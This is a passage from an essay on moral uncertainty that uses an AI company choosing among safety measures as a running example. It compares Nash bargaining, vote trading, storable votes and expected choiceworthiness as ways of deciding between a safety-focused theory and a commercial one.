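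The commercial delegate gives up 12 more points for safety than in the narrower bargain. Whether it is worse off depends on what would otherwise have happened to ordinary business. If the parliament had settled business separately, the non-endangerment delegate would have had a 20% chance of running it, and the commercial delegate would have lost 20 points in expectation.

| What the delegates settle together | Risk cut | Commercial delegate's total loss |
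|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 |
| The four measures, with business separate | 50 | 28 |
| The measures and business | 70 | 20 |

Both delegates gain each time the agenda widens. The commercial delegate would object only if it could otherwise keep ordinary business out of the parliament altogether, because it would then lose 12 points by widening the agenda.

### How much a wide agenda is worth

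A simple formula shows how the non-endangerment delegate's share of safety depends on what else is on the agenda. Suppose the company can adopt any share s of full safety at a constant price. Let w be what full safety costs the commercial delegate, and V what it gains by getting its way on the other issues. The non-endangerment delegate has credence p and concedes all the other issues. Under the anti-utopia point, the weighted Nash formula maximises

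s^p × (w + V − ws)^(1 − p)

At the maximum, p/s = (1 − p)w/(w + V − ws), so ws = p(w + V) and

s = p(1 + V/w)

If this exceeds 1, the company adopts full safety and s is 1. In effect, the delegate receives a fraction p of everything the commercial delegate has at stake and uses it all for safety. With no other issues, V is 0 and the share equals the credence, as in Proposition 1. The table shows the results for a credence of 0.2 when the commercial delegate's total stake is 100.

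| Cost of full safety (w) | Other issues (V) | Multiplier (1 + V/w) | Share of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 20 | 100% (capped) |
| 20 | 80 | 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | 1.05 | 21% |

When full safety would take up only a small part of the business, a modest credence is enough for the delegate to secure it. When full safety would take up most of the business, the other issues are worth too little to trade for much safety, so the delegate gets a share of safety barely larger than its credence. A company that sells almost nothing except its newest models is in the last row if full safety means not training them.

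A theory with a credence of only 0.01 could also secure full safety, if this required the commercial delegate to give up no more than 1% of its total stake. This is less fanatical than it may look, because the commercial delegate would never have to give up more than that 1%, however terrible the risk is according to the theory.

In the running example, V and w are both 100, so the formula gives a share of 40%. The non-endangerment delegate won 70% instead, because some measures required it to concede less than others for the same amount of safety, and it secured those first.

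The multiplier is smaller with a random dictator point. The same calculation gives s = p(1 + pV/w) for the credence-weighted formula and s = p(1 + V/2w) for the equal-weighted one, again capped at 1. With a credence of 0.2 and V equal to w, the share falls from 40% to 24% with the credence-weighted formula and 30% with the equal-weighted one. A wide agenda still helps, but how much depends on the modeller's choice of disagreement point.

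### Promises over time

The delegates may want to trade decisions that the company will make at different times. Lloyd shows what they can gain from this with a case called "Priorities", in which a decision maker has 100 units of a resource to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. She has equal credence in two theories. Each unit is worth 10 if spent on D, 2 on E and 1 on F under the first theory, and 1, 2 and 10 under the second.

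Without a contract, each delegate spends its half of each budget on whichever available good it prefers. Together they buy 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, which is worth 750 to each delegate. With a contract, the second delegate agrees that the whole first budget will go to D, and in return the first agrees that the whole second budget will go to F, which is worth 1,100 to each.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) applies the idea to someone choosing between meat and salad. She has 40% credence in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in one that permits it. The permissive theory's delegate could agree to the salad in return for more charity work later. It could also use its larger credence to insist on meat, but Plant expects it to hold back because it will want the other delegate's cooperation in future.

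A lexical delegate has no reason to break a promise about its second tier if keeping it doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. For example, if the non-endangerment delegate gets stronger security this year by promising to leave next year's prices alone, it can keep that promise without increasing the risk. But if it promised to accept a riskier release next year, it would want to break the promise once it had the security. Lloyd avoids this problem by stipulating that the delegates expect their contracts to be fully enforced.

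The decision maker might not do what the contract requires. Lloyd thinks that if she fails to buy D now, she should still buy F later. In his view, the first delegate has already received its side of the bargain, because it determined what she ought to have done. But a delegate whose first tier is the actual risk to the public gains little from this. If the company skipped the promised testing but still gave the commercial delegate its side of the bargain, the non-endangerment delegate would have given up influence without getting any reduction in risk.

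Delegates can also make promises that depend on uncertain events. In another of Lloyd's cases, a decision maker has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. Under one theory, a possible use of the later money would be a disaster. In a contract that works like insurance, that theory's delegate gives up its preferred use of the current budget, and the other delegate promises that 75 units instead of 50 will go to the safe use if the later money arrives. A non-endangerment delegate could similarly give way on ordinary business decisions now in return for tighter security if the company's next model turned out to be dangerous.

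But if the money arrives, Lloyd thinks the decision maker should replace the original terms with what the delegates would have agreed to if they had known it was coming. She would then put only 55 units into the safe use. He argues that a theory should not benefit from her earlier ignorance. The insured delegate, though, would see this as getting less than it was promised after making all the concessions it agreed to. This rule is particularly bad for a delegate concerned with catastrophes, since such a delegate would mostly be bargaining for protection against unlikely events.

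Lloyd takes the same approach when credences change. The decision maker should reconstruct the whole series of bargains as if she had always had her current credences, so that the "dead hand" of her past ones does not govern her. Suppose V equals w, and the non-endangerment delegate has conceded this year's business in return for 40% of full safety next year. If the leaders' credence in its theory then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it is entitled to only 20% under the formula, and it is not compensated for conceding the business. The rule is still reasonable, because leaders who have largely stopped believing a theory have little reason to keep acting on it. But under this rule the delegate cannot count on a promise of future safety as it could on safety measures adopted now.

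Because credences can change, the delegates also care about what the decision maker studies. Plant imagines a philanthropist who has 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and suspects that studying moral philosophy would bring her to 50% in each. Her studies would then shift resources from the second theory's delegate to the first's. A lexical delegate in either position would sacrifice its entire second tier to bring about or prevent the study.

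In Lloyd's model, each delegate is certain that its own theory is true, so it expects any reliable inquiry to confirm that theory. Both delegates would therefore make sacrifices to have the inquiry done, and a lexical one would sacrifice any amount of second-tier value. Neither delegate's willingness to do so is a sensible guide to how much a company should spend on ethical research, so the modeller has good reason to leave that decision off the agenda.

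### A delegate with nothing to sell

The non-endangerment delegate could trade away its influence over ordinary business because it had some preference, however weak, about how to run it. If it has no preference, any outcome in which the business does badly for no gain in safety is off the Pareto frontier, because the commercial delegate could do better without making the other delegate worse off. At the anti-utopia point, the commercial delegate therefore keeps its business and loses only its 100-point stake in the safety measures. The bargain returns to a risk cut of 50, with the commercial delegate losing 8 points.

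The delegate would still have something to bargain with if the modeller used the version of the anti-utopia point that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt base on all the options. But V would then depend on how badly anyone could possibly run the business, which is the same fault that the reckless plan exposed.

With the Pareto frontier version, a very weak second-tier preference can raise the risk cut from 50 to 70. The effect depends on how much the commercial delegate would lose if the non-endangerment delegate got its way, not on how much the non-endangerment delegate cares. A slight preference for free products could therefore increase the risk cut a great deal, while a strong preference about the office carpets would barely change it. An issue on which the delegates agree adds nothing to V. A modeller should include a second-tier preference only if the moral theory supports it, since inventing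 one could change the company's safety policy.

Sometimes a delegate wants a concession but has nothing to offer for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for a car when a malaria charity asks him for the money. He is fairly confident in a common-sense theory that permits him to give the money or keep it, but has some credence in a utilitarian theory that requires him to give. The utilitarian delegate has nothing that the common-sense delegate wants, but the common-sense delegate doesn't mind how George spends its share. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore accept that George may donate either everything or only the share that matches his credence in utilitarianism. They consider this an attractive compromise because it makes morality demanding only for people who are fairly confident that it is.

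A theory that is indifferent between all outcomes causes a more technical problem. It never gains anything, so every option's Nash product is zero and the formula gives no way to choose between them. Greaves points out that this happens even if the decision maker has only a tiny credence in the theory. The simplest fix is to leave the theory out of the product. The remaining credences don't need to be rescaled, because multiplying all the exponents by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the largest product.

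### Is the width of the agenda arbitrary?

Under the Nash approach, bargaining over decisions jointly can give different results from bargaining over them separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious objection, which they call the problem of small worlds. In principle, the right agenda includes every decision a person will ever face, but nobody can bargain over all of them. A practical method should therefore give much the same answer when applied to a smaller set of decisions. The Nash approach does not, and any choice of a smaller set seems arbitrary.

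MEC avoids this problem if the issues are separable and the scale stays fixed. With a weight of W on each point of risk, the company adopts a measure whenever 0.2 × W × risk cut is more than 0.8 × cost, whether it considers the measures one at a time or as a package. This was one of two reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards MEC in 2019. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question whether bargaining or their preferred form of MEC is better.

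Plant thinks the problem is only practical. He describes a student who has to choose a career and decide where to donate, with 40% credence in a theory that prioritises existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises poverty. Separate bargains would split both her career and her donations between the two causes, though she is unlikely to succeed in either field if she divides her time. In a joint bargain, she might specialise in one field and give much more of her money to the other cause. Planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and Plant doesn't think that complexity is a reason to adopt a simplistic rule.

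Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. They acknowledge that narrow decisions can add up to a sequence that every theory considers worse than another available one, while an agenda that covers everything gives little practical guidance. Lloyd argues that his theory avoids the problem because its contracts can cover all of a person's future choices. But he admits that any real application would have to take those choices into account, and he leaves finding a workable approximation to future research.

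Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, which they call decisionism. The parliament exists to help someone decide what to do, so the options should be the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should bargain over them jointly. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless she knows she is about to die, so the options usually cover much less than that. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what exactly it takes to be able to decide on something.

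Suppose an AI company's safety committee can decide on the four measures but has no authority over prices. If the committee convenes the parliament, the parliament agrees on a risk cut of 50. If the board convenes it and can approve the safety plan and the year's business plan in one vote, the risk cut is 70. The leaders' credences and the measures are the same in both cases, and an executive who wanted to spend less on safety could get the smaller cut by narrowing the committee's authority.

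A defender of decisionism can reply that the decision maker is the company, which can decide on both plans however it divides the work between committees. This seems right, and it prevents the most obvious manipulation. Some arbitrariness remains, since a company that is better at planning can decide on more things at once. But extending the agenda into the future may make little difference. A five-year plan includes more ordinary business than a one-year plan, but also more years of paying for safety. If V and w grow in proportion, the share p(1 + V/w) stays the same. Adding new kinds of business has a larger effect, because it raises V without raising w.

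The modeller also has a reason to prefer a wider agenda. In the running example, both delegates do better each time the parliament combines matters it would otherwise settle separately, so neither has grounds to object to combining them. The modeller can therefore include as many issues as the company can decide on at once, then test the result by adding another. If the non-endangerment delegate has already won full safety, a wider agenda cannot increase its share.

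## Deciding by votes and vote trades

A bargaining formula determines an outcome directly from the delegates' preferences. In Bostrom's original proposal, the delegates also vote, so the voting rule affects how much they can offer one another. Suppose the AI company's parliament has 100 seats, 20 for non-endangerment delegates and 80 for commercial delegates. Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins, so when the commercial delegates vote for no safety measures, the company adopts none.

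Under plurality voting, a wider agenda doesn't help the minority. In joint bargaining, it could give up its influence over ordinary business in return for safety, but here it has no such influence, because the commercial delegates win every vote on business too. Nobody will trade anything for its 20 votes, since they cannot change a result. As Rethink Priorities points out, plurality voting gives the same result as "my favourite theory" whenever each theory has a different favourite option.

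Approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, leaves more room for agreement, but the result depends on what they count as acceptable. In Rethink Priorities' online parliament, delegates by default approve anything that gives them at least 80% of their best possible score. At that threshold, the commercial delegates would approve the eight packages that cost 20 or less, and the non-endangerment delegates would approve only packages that cut risk by 80 or more. No package meets both standards, so the eight cheap ones tie, including the option of doing nothing. If the threshold is 70%, the combination of testing, delay and stronger security wins with all 100 votes.

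### Bargaining as if a lottery will decide

Newberry and Ord want even a small minority to have some influence, so they propose the following procedure:

1. Each delegate gets one vote on each motion.
2. Before voting, the delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. They vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This is proportional chances voting.
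4. The decision maker ignores the lottery and adopts the option with the most votes.

If the company's delegates make no deal, they expect the random dictator point, which cuts risk by 20 at a cost of 20. Both sides gain by voting instead for testing with a short delay, which cuts risk by 50 at a cost of 8. That package gets all 100 votes and wins whether or not the lottery is real.

Several other packages, including testing alone, would also leave both sides better off than the lottery. The voting rule doesn't determine which one is adopted, so the modeller still needs a bargaining solution such as Nash's.

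The deal also has to be binding. The table shows what the delegates expect if one or both sides break it and vote for their favourite options instead.

| | Commercial side keeps the deal | Commercial side breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-endangerment side keeps the deal | Risk cut 50, cost 8 | Risk cut 10, cost 1.6 |
| Non-endangerment side breaks it | Risk cut 60, cost 26.4 | Risk cut 20, cost 20 |

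Each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other side does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raises this prisoner's dilemma but does not settle it. Lexical delegates are especially unreliable partners because, unless honesty is on their first tier, they will break a promise for any further reduction in risk.

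### Kira's dinner again

Newberry and Ord guessed that Kira's parliament would choose the lentil curry. But if dinner is the only motion, the linguine with clams has a better chance.

The rule against pork permits both the linguine and the curry. Suppose that without a trade, its 20 delegates would split their votes evenly between these dishes, giving the pie and the linguine 40 votes each and the curry 20. If the 40 human-welfare delegates score the pie at 1, the linguine at 0.9 and the curry at 0, this lottery is worth 0.76 to them. The anti-pork delegates can offer to vote only for the linguine if the human-welfare delegates do the same. The linguine would then get 90 votes, and the lottery would be worth 0.81 to the human-welfare delegates, so they would accept.

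If the human-welfare delegates liked the linguine less, they would give up fewer votes for the pie, but the linguine would still come first. The 10 animal-welfare delegates can't make a better offer, because they already vote against the pie. Their strong objection to the clams gives them no extra power unless they can give way on other motions.

### Lottery tickets and the trolley

When a choice cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues use lottery tickets instead of votes. Before the draw, the delegates can make contracts about what they will do if they win.

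In one of their cases, a flood has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. If the decision maker blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She has equal credence in a theory that values all the animals equally and one that values a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe.

| | Equal value | Canaries worth a quarter |
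|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Coin toss between the two | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |

The delegates therefore agree to block neither shaft, whoever wins the draw. (Kaczmarek and colleagues put the last row at 16 and 8, which leads to the same agreement.)

In the trolley case, no contract is possible, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance that the decision maker pushes George. Critics object that a random draw should not determine whether it is appropriate to kill someone, especially when she is 90% confident that killing him is wrong. In the variant where she takes the most probable action instead, she leaves George alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this departure from their own model by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite plan.

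Taking the most probable action has the same effect as the last step of Newberry and Ord's procedure, and it disadvantages minorities. A participant in the LessWrong discussion observes that when a motion has only two options and no possible compromise, a small minority can never win, however much it cares. If the AI company faced ten separate safety decisions of this kind, the non-endangerment delegates would expect to win two but would lose all ten.

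### Misleading the delegates

Newberry and Ord's procedure works only if the delegates don't know about its last step, in which the most popular option wins. If the commercial delegates knew this, they would have no reason to concede anything. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but say we can simply stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know.

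Deceiving the delegates affects the company's decision, even though it wrongs nobody because they are imaginary. The commercial delegates give up 8 points to avoid a 20% chance of losing 100, although they were never in danger of losing. One can defend this by treating the lottery, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do, as a measure of what each theory is entitled to rather than a prediction of what would happen. But then the minority can fairly complain whenever a deal gives it only a chance of something, such as a 20% chance of the delay, because the company will never carry out the less popular option.

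A real lottery would avoid both complaints, but the company would sometimes have to carry out an option that few delegates supported. If the delegates were an actual committee, the lottery would probably have to be real, because they would soon find out if it were fake.

### When any two groups make a majority

The minority's position under majority rule changes if a third group joins the parliament. Suppose the leaders have credence 0.2 in the non-endangerment theory, 0.45 in the commercial theory and 0.35 in a theory centred on what the company owes its staff. The three groups then have 20, 45 and 35 delegates respectively, so any two of them make a majority.

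The delegates hold a separate vote on each of four motions. The table gives each group's gain or loss if a motion passes. The staff delegates dislike both safety measures because they mean extra work.

| Motion | Non-endangerment (20) | Commercial (45) | Staff (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Risk cut 30 | −2 | −2 |
| Stronger security | Risk cut 20 | −12 | −3 |
| Staff bonus | Slightly against | −8 | +10 |
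| Cheaper office | Slightly against | +10 | −8 |

Without trades, every motion fails. But the non-endangerment delegates can change the result on the bonus and the office by switching sides. They care about these motions only on their second tier, so they will trade their votes for any gain in safety.

The non-endangerment delegates first agree to support the bonus if the staff delegates support stronger security. Both motions pass by 55 to 45, and the staff delegates gain 7 points. They then agree to support the cheaper office if the commercial delegates support outside testing. Both of these motions pass by 65 to 35, and the commercial delegates gain 8 points.

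| Motions that pass | Risk cut | Commercial | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security and bonus | 20 | −20 | +7 |
| All four | 50 | −12 | −3 |

With a fifth of the seats, the non-endangerment delegates have won every safety measure on the agenda. Each of the other two groups gained from its own trade but lost more from the other group's trade, so both are worse off than if nobody had traded.

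The non-endangerment delegates have more power than their credence warrants because a majority vote depends only on which groups can form a majority. They would have the same power if they held 2 seats and the other two groups held 49 each, and none if either of the other groups held 51. Their lexical priority also makes them attractive partners, because they offer the other groups 7 or 8 points. The commercial and staff delegates would each gain only 2 points if they traded with each other and passed only the bonus and the office.

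But if the commercial and staff delegates trade with each other first, the non-endangerment delegates have no pivotal votes left to trade and get no reduction in risk. Any two groups could also vote to expel the third. According to the LessWrong discussion, participants at two workshops had failed to solve a similar problem, in which a coalition votes to create a successor that represents only its own members. The modeller can avoid this by keeping the parliament's membership off the agenda.

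Under proportional chances voting, no vote is pivotal, since each vote changes the odds by one percentage point. If each group voted for its own favourite package, the expected risk cut would be 10, and the commercial and staff delegates would each expect to lose 1.1 points. Passing everything except stronger security is the only definite package that all three groups prefer to this lottery. It cuts risk by 30, and the commercial and staff delegates break even. The non-endangerment delegates still get more than a fifth of the available safety, but the result no longer depends on who trades first.

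### Where vote trading leads

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that trades can leave everyone worse off. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, work through their example, in which three voters face six motions. Each voter gains 3 from each of two motions, gains 2 from each of another two and loses 4 from each of the remaining two. Every motion has two supporters, so all six pass and each voter has a net gain of 2. But any two voters can trade votes so that each gives up a motion worth 2 to them and defeats one on which they would lose 4. The first pair to trade go up from 2 to 4, while the third voter drops to −4. Once every pair has traded, all six motions have failed and everyone has 0.

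Economists also disagreed about whether vote trading would ever stop. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, prove that some finite sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation, in which no group can make a further trade that benefits all its members. In their model, votes are like physical ballots that change hands. In a simple trade, each voter gives up votes on a motion they care less about for votes on one they care more about. If each ballot is weighted by how much its holder cares about the motion, every such trade raises the total weight of the traders' ballots, which cannot rise forever.

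In more complicated trades the total can fall, and some sequences of trades cycle. Trading still ends eventually if every beneficial trade always has some chance of happening. If all voters can trade together, the stable outcome is also Pareto optimal. That rules out Riker and Brams's result, which depends on allowing trades only between pairs.

Casella and Palfrey's theorem uses only the order in which voters rank the outcomes, so it can cover a lexical delegate without putting its preferences on a utility scale. But they assume that a voter's view of one motion doesn't depend on which others pass. This assumption holds for a minimiser when the risk reductions from separate measures add together, but not for an all-or-nothing absolutist, who has a first-tier reason to support the delay only if the other three measures also pass.

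In the company's case, whether trading settles depends on whether the delegates exchange ballots or promises. If they hand over ballots, the non-endangerment delegates have 55 of the votes on security and 65 on testing, and the others can't reverse these measures. If they only make promises that they can renegotiate, the commercial and staff delegates can agree to reject all four motions. The staff delegates would then want to trade security for the bonus again, and the process would start over.

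This is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The classic example, which Newberry and Ord use, has three equally probable theories that rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect of the parliament, but think that almost any method must accept something like it to avoid fanaticism.

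When the votes form a cycle, whoever sets their order can decide the result. Suppose the company's parliament votes between two of the three outcomes in the last table, and then between the winner and the third. Whichever outcome enters last wins, so the risk cut can be 0, 20 or 50, depending on the order.

Vote trading does not reliably solve this problem. Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce majority cycles. But Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three motions in which a majority prefers one outcome to every other, yet trading leads voters away from it. They show that this cannot happen with only three voters or only two motions. Looking further ahead may not help either. Casella and Macé report that voters who judge each trade by where the whole sequence will end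 may be unable to reach a stable allocation of votes.

Whoever groups the motions can also exploit the voters. Casella and Macé describe a result by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which three voters face three motions, each worth 3 to one voter and −2 to the other two. All three fail if the voters consider them separately. But a chair can split each motion in half and pair halves of different motions to make three bills. Two voters gain half a point from each bill, so all the bills pass and every voter ends up 1 point worse off. A modeller who lets the company's management group the motions could give management similar power over the parliament.

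### Saving votes for what matters

*Storable Votes* (Casella, 2002) proposes letting voters save votes from one decision to use on another, instead of trading them with each other. A minority can then concentrate its votes on the decisions it cares about most. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) finds that the minority wins only when it cares strongly and the majority cares weakly.

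Suppose the parliament with 20 non-endangerment delegates and 80 commercial delegates votes on the four safety measures and two important business decisions, and a tie defeats a motion. Over the six decisions, the non-endangerment delegates have 120 votes and the commercial delegates have 480. The non-endangerment delegates could put all 120 on a single motion, so the commercial delegates need 120 on each motion they want to be sure of defeating. They have enough votes to do this on only four of the six. If they protect both business decisions, they can also defeat the two costliest safety measures, which are stronger security and not training the next model. They would then concede testing and the delay, which together cut risk by 50 at a cost of 8.

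This is not a firm prediction, because the commercial delegates could risk spreading their votes more thinly. But storable votes give the minority some influence without a lottery, a trading partner or deception. Casella expects them to make voters better off on average if there are enough voters, preferences are not too polarised, or voters make enough decisions. The published version, Casella (2005), proves this only for two voters. Casella and Macé consider storable votes more promising than vote trading, but part of their case depends on adding up voters' gains, and a moral parliament has no common scale for doing so.

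## How much safety the non-endangerment delegate wins

In the bargain over the four safety measures, a delegate with a credence of 0.2 wins half the available safety, well above the benchmark of 20%, while the commercial delegate loses 8% of its stake. The lexical priority might have won the delegate more than its due, or the result might hold only for that credence. One can test both possibilities by changing one input at a time while keeping the anti-utopia point and the credence-weighted formula.

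### Changing the credence

With only the four measures on the table, the results for different credences are as follows.

| Credence | Risk cut | Cost | Risk cut divided by credence (as a percentage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 47 | 1 |

Some of these results are lotteries. With a credence of 0.1, the company adopts outside testing for certain and has a 28% chance of adopting the short delay. With a credence of 0.8, it adopts the three cheaper measures and has a one-in-three chance of not training the next model.

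The delegate wins the most safety relative to its credence when that credence is low, because the bargain starts with the measures that remove the most risk per point of cost. Testing removes 15 points of risk per point of cost, while not training the next model removes less than half a point. A delegate with little power uses all of it to get testing. A more powerful delegate also gets the other efficient measures, then has to use its remaining power on ones that remove less risk for the same cost.

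The formula determines the credence at which each measure enters the bargain. Suppose the company has already agreed to testing, so the delegates' gains are 30 and 98. The delay would raise the first gain by 20, or 67%, and lower the second by 6, or 6%. A small chance of the delay therefore raises the weighted product if p × 0.67 is more than (1 − p) × 0.06, which is true when the credence p is above about 0.08. Each further increase in the chance of the delay adds a smaller percentage to the first gain, so the delay becomes certain only when p reaches 0.14.

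| Measure | Risk cut per point of cost | Has some chance above a credence of | Certain from a credence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 15 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A short delay | 3.3 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Stronger security | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Not training the next model | 0.4 | 0.70 | 1 |

The company adopts testing and the delay at any credence from 0.14 to about 0.25, and adds stronger security at any credence from 0.34 to 0.7. Its leaders would struggle to say whether their credence in a moral theory is 0.15 or 0.24, but they don't need to, because the company adopts the same measures at both.

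When the non-endangerment theory has a credence above 0.7, the risk cut equals that credence exactly. The delegates are bargaining only over the measure that takes the commercial delegate to its worst result, and the non-endangerment delegate no longer gets any bonus. The commercial delegate benefits from the measures' uneven costs instead. When the commercial theory has a credence of only 0.2, its delegate still keeps 53% of its stake, because most of what it could lose would come from a measure that removes relatively little risk for its cost.

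Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that choosing the largest weighted product is the same as choosing the largest credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, which helps to explain why the formula favours minorities. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so raising a delegate's gain from 10 to 20 counts for as much as raising it from 40 to 80. Even a small increase for a delegate that has very little can therefore raise the sum considerably.

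### Changing the form of the priority

All these results are for a minimiser, which values every reduction in risk. At a credence of 0.2, an all-or-nothing absolutist gets only a 20% chance of all four measures. For a threshold holder, the result depends on how much it takes to meet the threshold.

Suppose a threshold holder sees no value in a risk reduction that falls short of its threshold, and treats extra safety beyond the threshold as a second-tier consideration. The delegates then bargain over the probability of meeting the threshold. This probability is the threshold holder's credence divided by the smallest share of the commercial delegate's stake that must be given up to meet the threshold, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.

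| Risk cut the delegate requires | Cheapest adequate package | Cost | Chance of getting it at a credence of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Testing and delay | 8 | 100% |
| 70 | Testing, delay and security | 20 | 100% |
| 80 | Testing, delay and no next model | 88 | 23% |
| 100 | All four | 100 | 20% |

A delegate content with testing and the delay is fully satisfied once its credence reaches 0.08. A delegate that requires a risk cut of 70 needs a credence of 0.2, which is exactly what it has in the running example. It wins more safety than the minimiser, although the minimiser would also have liked stronger security. This is because the minimiser already gets much of what it wants from testing and the delay, so the formula gives less weight to its claim on the next measure, while the delegate that requires 70 gets nothing it wants from a cut of 50. But if the threshold rises to 80, the expected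 risk cut falls to 18, because the delegate then needs the company not to train the next model, and that package costs 88.

An inflexible demand therefore helps the delegate if the demand can be met and hurts it otherwise. The minimiser can't exploit this by pretending to have a threshold of 70, because the modeller sets its preferences. But a modeller who is unsure whether a moral theory requires the least possible risk or a reasonable level of safety can change the company's policy by choosing between them.

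The modeller's treatment of extra safety matters even more. If the non-endangerment delegate doesn't care about safety beyond a cut of 50, packages that cost more than 8 are no longer on the Pareto frontier, because the commercial delegate could save money without making the other delegate worse off. The commercial delegate's worst result on the frontier is then a cost of 8 instead of 100. By Proposition 1, the non-endangerment delegate gets only a 20% chance of testing and the delay. Its first-tier demands are the same as before, but the commercial delegate now has much less to lose from disagreement. The lower chance is hard to justify on moral grounds, and it is another reason to be cautious about a disagreement point that depends on the list of options.

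### Does the lexical priority cause the gain?

We can isolate the effect of the exchange rate between risk and commercial value by keeping the minimiser's priority and assuming that each point of risk reduction takes exactly one point from the commercial delegate. With a credence of 0.2, the minimiser now gets a risk cut of 20, and the commercial delegate loses 20 points. The minimiser still refuses absolutely to trade, but it wins no more than the benchmark.

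Removing the lexical priority requires a wider agenda, because a delegate that bargains only over safety measures has no second-tier goods to refuse. Suppose the delegates also bargain over the company's ordinary business, which is worth 100 points to the commercial delegate. The lexical delegate won a risk cut of 70 in this bargain by conceding the whole business. Now suppose that an ordinary delegate, which would trade safety for influence over the business at a fixed rate, takes its place, and that the delegates can divide control of the business in any proportion.

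| Value of full safety compared with full control of the business | Risk cut | Share of the business won | Commercial delegate's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 30 | 34% | 36 |
| 0.5 times | 50 | 18% | 26 |
| Equal | 70 | 0% | 20 |
| Lexical priority for safety | 70 | 0% | 20 |

An ordinary delegate that values full safety and full control of the business equally gets the same deal as the lexical delegate. It would get that deal even if it valued full safety only about 0.64 times as much as full control. If full safety is worth k times as much to it as full control, then at a risk cut of 70 its gain is 70k points and the commercial delegate's is 180. Giving it one more point of business would raise its gain by a fraction 1/(70k) and lower the commercial delegate's by 1/180. This raises the weighted product only if 0.2/(70k) is more than 0.8/180, which requires k to be below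 about 0.64. Above that level, the delegate leaves the whole business to its opponent, and valuing safety more doesn't change the deal.

The priority does matter under other procedures. It weakened the delegate when the commercial side could make one final offer, and it made the delegate an attractive partner for vote trades. But in the Nash bargain, the delegate gets more than its credence because the other side loses little by granting some safety, and because the delegate has something else to give up. A delegate with ordinary preferences can use both advantages too.

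### The same company under other rules

MEC can use a common scale that equalises the range between each theory's best and worst available options, an approach Greaves and Cotton-Barratt attribute to Lockhart and Andrew Sepielli. The running example already does this, since both scores run from 0 to 100. At a credence of 0.2, MEC picks the package with the highest value of 0.2 × risk cut + 0.8 × (100 − cost). Testing adds 6 points for safety and subtracts 1.6 for cost, so the company adopts it. The delay adds 4 and subtracts 4.8, so the company rejects it, along with the two more expensive measures.

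| Credence | Nash bargain | MEC with equal ranges | My favourite theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Cut 30, cost 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.1 | Cut 36, cost 3.7 | Cut 30, cost 2 | Nothing |
| 0.2 | Cut 50, cost 8 | Cut 30, cost 2 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | Cut 70, cost 20 | Cut 70, cost 20 | Tie |
| 0.8 | Cut 80, cost 47 | Cut 100, cost 100 | Cut 100, cost 100 |

The bargain gives the non-endangerment delegate more than MEC does when its credence is low, and less when its credence is high. At a credence of 0.8, MEC stops the company from training its next model, and the commercial delegate loses its whole stake. Under my favourite theory, the same happens once the credence passes 0.5.

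These MEC results depend on equalising the ranges. Another proposal equalises the standard deviation of each theory's scores. Over all sixteen packages, this makes one point of risk worth about 1.6 points of cost. The delay then adds 6.4 points and subtracts 4.8, so MEC picks testing with the delay, as the Nash bargain does. MEC makes the same choice, though by a narrow margin, if the standard deviations are calculated over only the six definite packages on the Pareto frontier. So the case for bargaining can't rest on the 20-point difference between a cut of 50 and a cut of 30, because a defender of MEC can remove that difference by changing the scale.

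Neither kind of rescaling represents what is distinctive about a lexical theory. If the modeller instead gives each point of risk infinite weight, the company adopts all four measures at any credence above zero in the non-endangerment theory. Even a credence of one in a trillion would be enough to stop the next model. MEC would also break down if the leaders had some credence in a theory that made building the model infinitely important, since it would have to weigh one infinity against another.

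### Is the delegate's share fanatical?

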